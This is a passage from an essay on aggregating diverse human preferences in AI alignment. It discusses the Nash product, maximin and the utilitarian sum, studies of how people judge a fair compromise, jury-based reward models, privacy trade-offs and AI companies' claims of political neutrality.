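People's preferences varied widely within every country, while the models clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends of the two scales. When the models answered in English, about 59% of people scored below the lowest-scoring model on at least one scale. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because people chose among prepared answers, while GPT-4o judged what the models wrote.

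The clustering matters for training because developers usually generate the answers that annotators compare. In 60% to 80% of cases, a model asked for four answers produced none that leaned traditional, or none that emphasised security. Someone grieving might want a reply that draws on her faith. If both answers she sees are secular, developers can't learn of that wish from her choice between them. Zhang and colleagues found that four standard methods learned such preferences poorly even from PRISM, which they describe as the most diverse open preference dataset. Maximin and the Nash product would fail in the same way, because no rule can protect a preference that is missing from the data.

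The repair takes little effort. The researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and training on comparisons of such answers worked better than training on answers sampled separately from 21 models. They used this approach to collect about 233,000 comparisons and published them.

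### What people judge to be a fair compromise

These audits show what existing models do. Moore and colleagues instead studied which rule people would want a decision-maker to follow, comparing the sum directly with the Nash product.

They told American participants that a local health department was considering three proposals affecting three equally large groups. The proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or costs, or lengthen lives. Participants had to pick "the best compromise". In one case, the proposals would save people these amounts, in dollars, on an average medical visit:

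| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum is highest for proposal two, and the Nash product is highest for proposal three. Across 18 such cases, participants who saw only the numbers chose the option with the highest Nash product in 116 of 216 responses, the option with the highest sum in 37, and the remaining option in 63.

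Other participants saw charts, one showing each proposal as an area that matched its sum and another as a volume that matched its product. Between 145 and 165 of 216 responses favoured the Nash product, depending on which charts people saw, and between 24 and 38 favoured the sum. The preference for the Nash product held even with the chart designed to suit the sum.

Charts may also have helped people understand the task. When the same proposal was best by both the sum and the product, people without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 responses, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. With charts, the figure was between 85 and 100.

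The main cases used only the values 1, 51 and 101, which limits what they can show. With three equal groups and these values, the two rules strictly disagree only when the sum favours giving two groups 101 and the third group 1, while the product favours giving everyone 51. Maximin also picks 51 for everyone, as would somebody who simply liked equal shares. A second set of cases, with values drawn at random from 1 to 101, showed the same preference for the product over the sum.

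Moore and colleagues report that people strongly preferred the Nash product to maximin as well. Apart from ties, the evidence for this must come from the random values, because with the three fixed values an option with a higher minimum always has a higher product too. They also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. The Nash product did better whenever the two rules disagreed, but at two settings of the penalty they never disagreed. People may therefore be adding up benefits and subtracting something for inequality rather than multiplying.

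The participants were a select group. All lived in the United States, and only about a fifth of those who took a qualifying test on reading charts passed it. The groups were always equal in size, so nobody had to weigh a small gain to ninety people against a large loss to ten.

The researchers gave the same cases to language models that are now several generations old. A 2023 version of GPT-4, given no description of either rule, chose the Nash product's option in 63 of 72 responses and never chose the sum's. But when both rules favoured the same option, it picked that option only 16 times out of 40. It could do the arithmetic when asked, so its choices were probably based on something other than either rule.

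In three existing datasets about moral judgements, the sum and the Nash product seldom disagreed. Moore and colleagues print a disagreement rate of 15% for the largest dataset, but their own counts, 1,521 disagreements in 98,694 cases, give 1.5%. The rates for the other two were 1.0% and 0.7%.

Moore and colleagues cite other experiments, by Bruner and by Frohlich and co-authors, in which people preferred the highest total to maximin. These findings are compatible with the earlier results, because someone can refuse to leave one group with almost nothing for the sake of a higher total and also refuse to give up large benefits for a tiny improvement for the worst off. The Nash product, a guaranteed minimum and a sum that gives extra weight to the worse off would all suit such a person.

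The rule for combining people's preferences may also matter less than having information about individuals. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues built a system that writes statements meant to win agreement from people who disagree. It predicted how much each person would agree with a statement, then ranked the statements by a utilitarian, Nash or Rawlsian rule. According to Moore and colleagues, all three versions beat a model that ignored individual preferences but differed little from one another.

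### What approval can justify

Popular support for a rule such as the Nash product is evidence against treating the sum of utilities as a neutral default that needs no defence, and it suggests which policies people would tolerate. But it cannot supply the justification that equal standing requires. If most people approved of the Nash product, and a developer cited that approval to a user whom the rule served badly, the developer would again be answering her complaint by pointing to how many other people approve.

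The participants in the health department study were impartial because they had nothing at stake, but that also means the study included no one who would lose. Stray and colleagues come closer to filling this gap by reporting each side's approval separately, which keeps a minority's rejection visible even when the majority is enthusiastic.

Even approval from the people who lose is limited evidence that an answer was fair to them, because they may not know what they lost. A student whose assistant never mentions the Pell Grant may be happy with its advice. Disapproval can mislead too. One participant disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers because they thought the other side was simply wrong. Under Scanlon's theory, an objection counts only if it is reasonable given what others would lose, and a rating from 1 to 5 doesn't show whether it is. To find out, developers have to ask people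 for their reasons. Stray and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both collected written explanations alongside their ratings, but neither group used them to decide whose objection was stronger.

### What the alternatives cost

Protecting a minority lowers the average if the developer would otherwise maximise the sum, as when the developer in the running example moves from A to B or C. But pooled training can pick the policy with the lowest average, as it did with seventy majority users and thirty minority users, and protecting the minority then raises the average.

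On contested political questions, getting most of the benefit of equal standing may take little work. In the approval study, GPT 5.4 wrote the balanced answers when prompted, without new training or any information about the person asking. But prompting for balance doesn't help when the system has to pick one refusal rule or one writing style.

Rules that compare people require data showing which comparisons came from the same person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a design that makes the whole procedure explicit. As in Park and colleagues' method, each annotator gets a personal reward model, here with individual weights on shared reward functions. For each request, the language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Anyone with access can then inspect the votes and see where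 the jurors disagreed. As values change, the developer recruits new annotators and fits only their weights, which takes far fewer resources than retraining.

The design adds work because the system must write and score several answers for every request. It also depends on shared reward functions, so if people come to care about something those functions don't capture, changing the weights won't account for it. Freedman has tested the idea only with simulated annotators, and the choice of voting rule substantially affected the results. The old problem of exaggeration also remains, since annotators can misstate their preferences to influence their own juror. Freedman recommends weighing resistance to strategic voting along with other properties when choosing a rule, but no single rule can fully combine them all.

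Training several models is another way to avoid one compromise for everyone. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, studied a method that trains a separate model for each way of weighting two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For weightings without their own model, they tried using the nearest existing model and blending the two models on either side. Both helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained for that weighting.

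A developer doesn't have to pay this cost for every pair of qualities. In one dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in only 3% of pairs of answers, and a single model could improve both. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77%. Checking for conflict before training could save money, but the check failed on a dataset rated by GPT-4, where long and repetitive answers distorted the scores. The experiments used small, old models and trained each one only once.

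Protecting groups also requires enough people in each one. Wu and Bodhwani warn that estimates become less certain as developers divide a population more finely, for example by age, gender and religion together. In the study of viewpoints, 1,208 people each answered three of 60 questions, so each question had about 60 respondents. If 5% of them held a particular view, only about three people's ratings would represent it.

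Collecting more personal data reduces privacy. *Necessary for What?* (2026) studies language models that answer surveys in place of real people, and examines when those models need a respondent's demographic record. It starts from data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold only the personal data its purpose requires. The models in this study made groups look more alike than they are, which is a problem for any developer who hopes to satisfy the principle by simulating minority users instead of asking them. The distortion was greatest for religion and ethnic origin, which are among the most sensitive kinds of data.

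A developer can reduce the loss of privacy by linking each person's comparisons under a random code and not asking about religion or ethnicity. These linked comparisons are enough to cluster people by preference. But a long series of choices about prayer, abortion or immigration can still reveal much of what the developer didn't ask. And without group labels, nobody can check whether the clusters hide a religious or ethnic minority that the system serves badly.

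### What developers say they do

AI companies address disagreement among users mainly as a matter of political neutrality. According to Stray and colleagues, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have published descriptions of their tests for neutrality, and companies have used such tests to tune their models. The tests look for a liberal or conservative slant without asking people on each side what they think of the answers, and the companies disclose little about the methods.

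Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta's stated goal for Llama 4 to articulate both sides of a contentious issue without favouring some views over others. Their results suggest that this goal is hard to meet. Llama Maverick, a Llama 4 model, had a gap of 0.11 between liberal and conservative approval, almost as large as GPT's.

A commitment to present both sides also doesn't specify an aggregation rule. A company could train for balance by averaging annotators' ratings of how balanced an answer seems, which would let a large group's idea of balance prevail. It could instead maximise the lower of the two sides' ratings. Users couldn't tell from the stated goal which method the company had chosen.

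Researchers have published alternatives, including MaxMin-RLHF and Collective Constitutional AI, which draws a model's written principles from members of the public. Neither audit identifies a deployed assistant trained with maximin, the Nash product or a comparison of individual complaints, though companies disclose so little that one could exist without outsiders knowing. An undisclosed assistant of this kind might give the ten minority users better answers, but they still couldn't find out whose losses the developer had compared with theirs, or how large a loss it was willing to let them bear.
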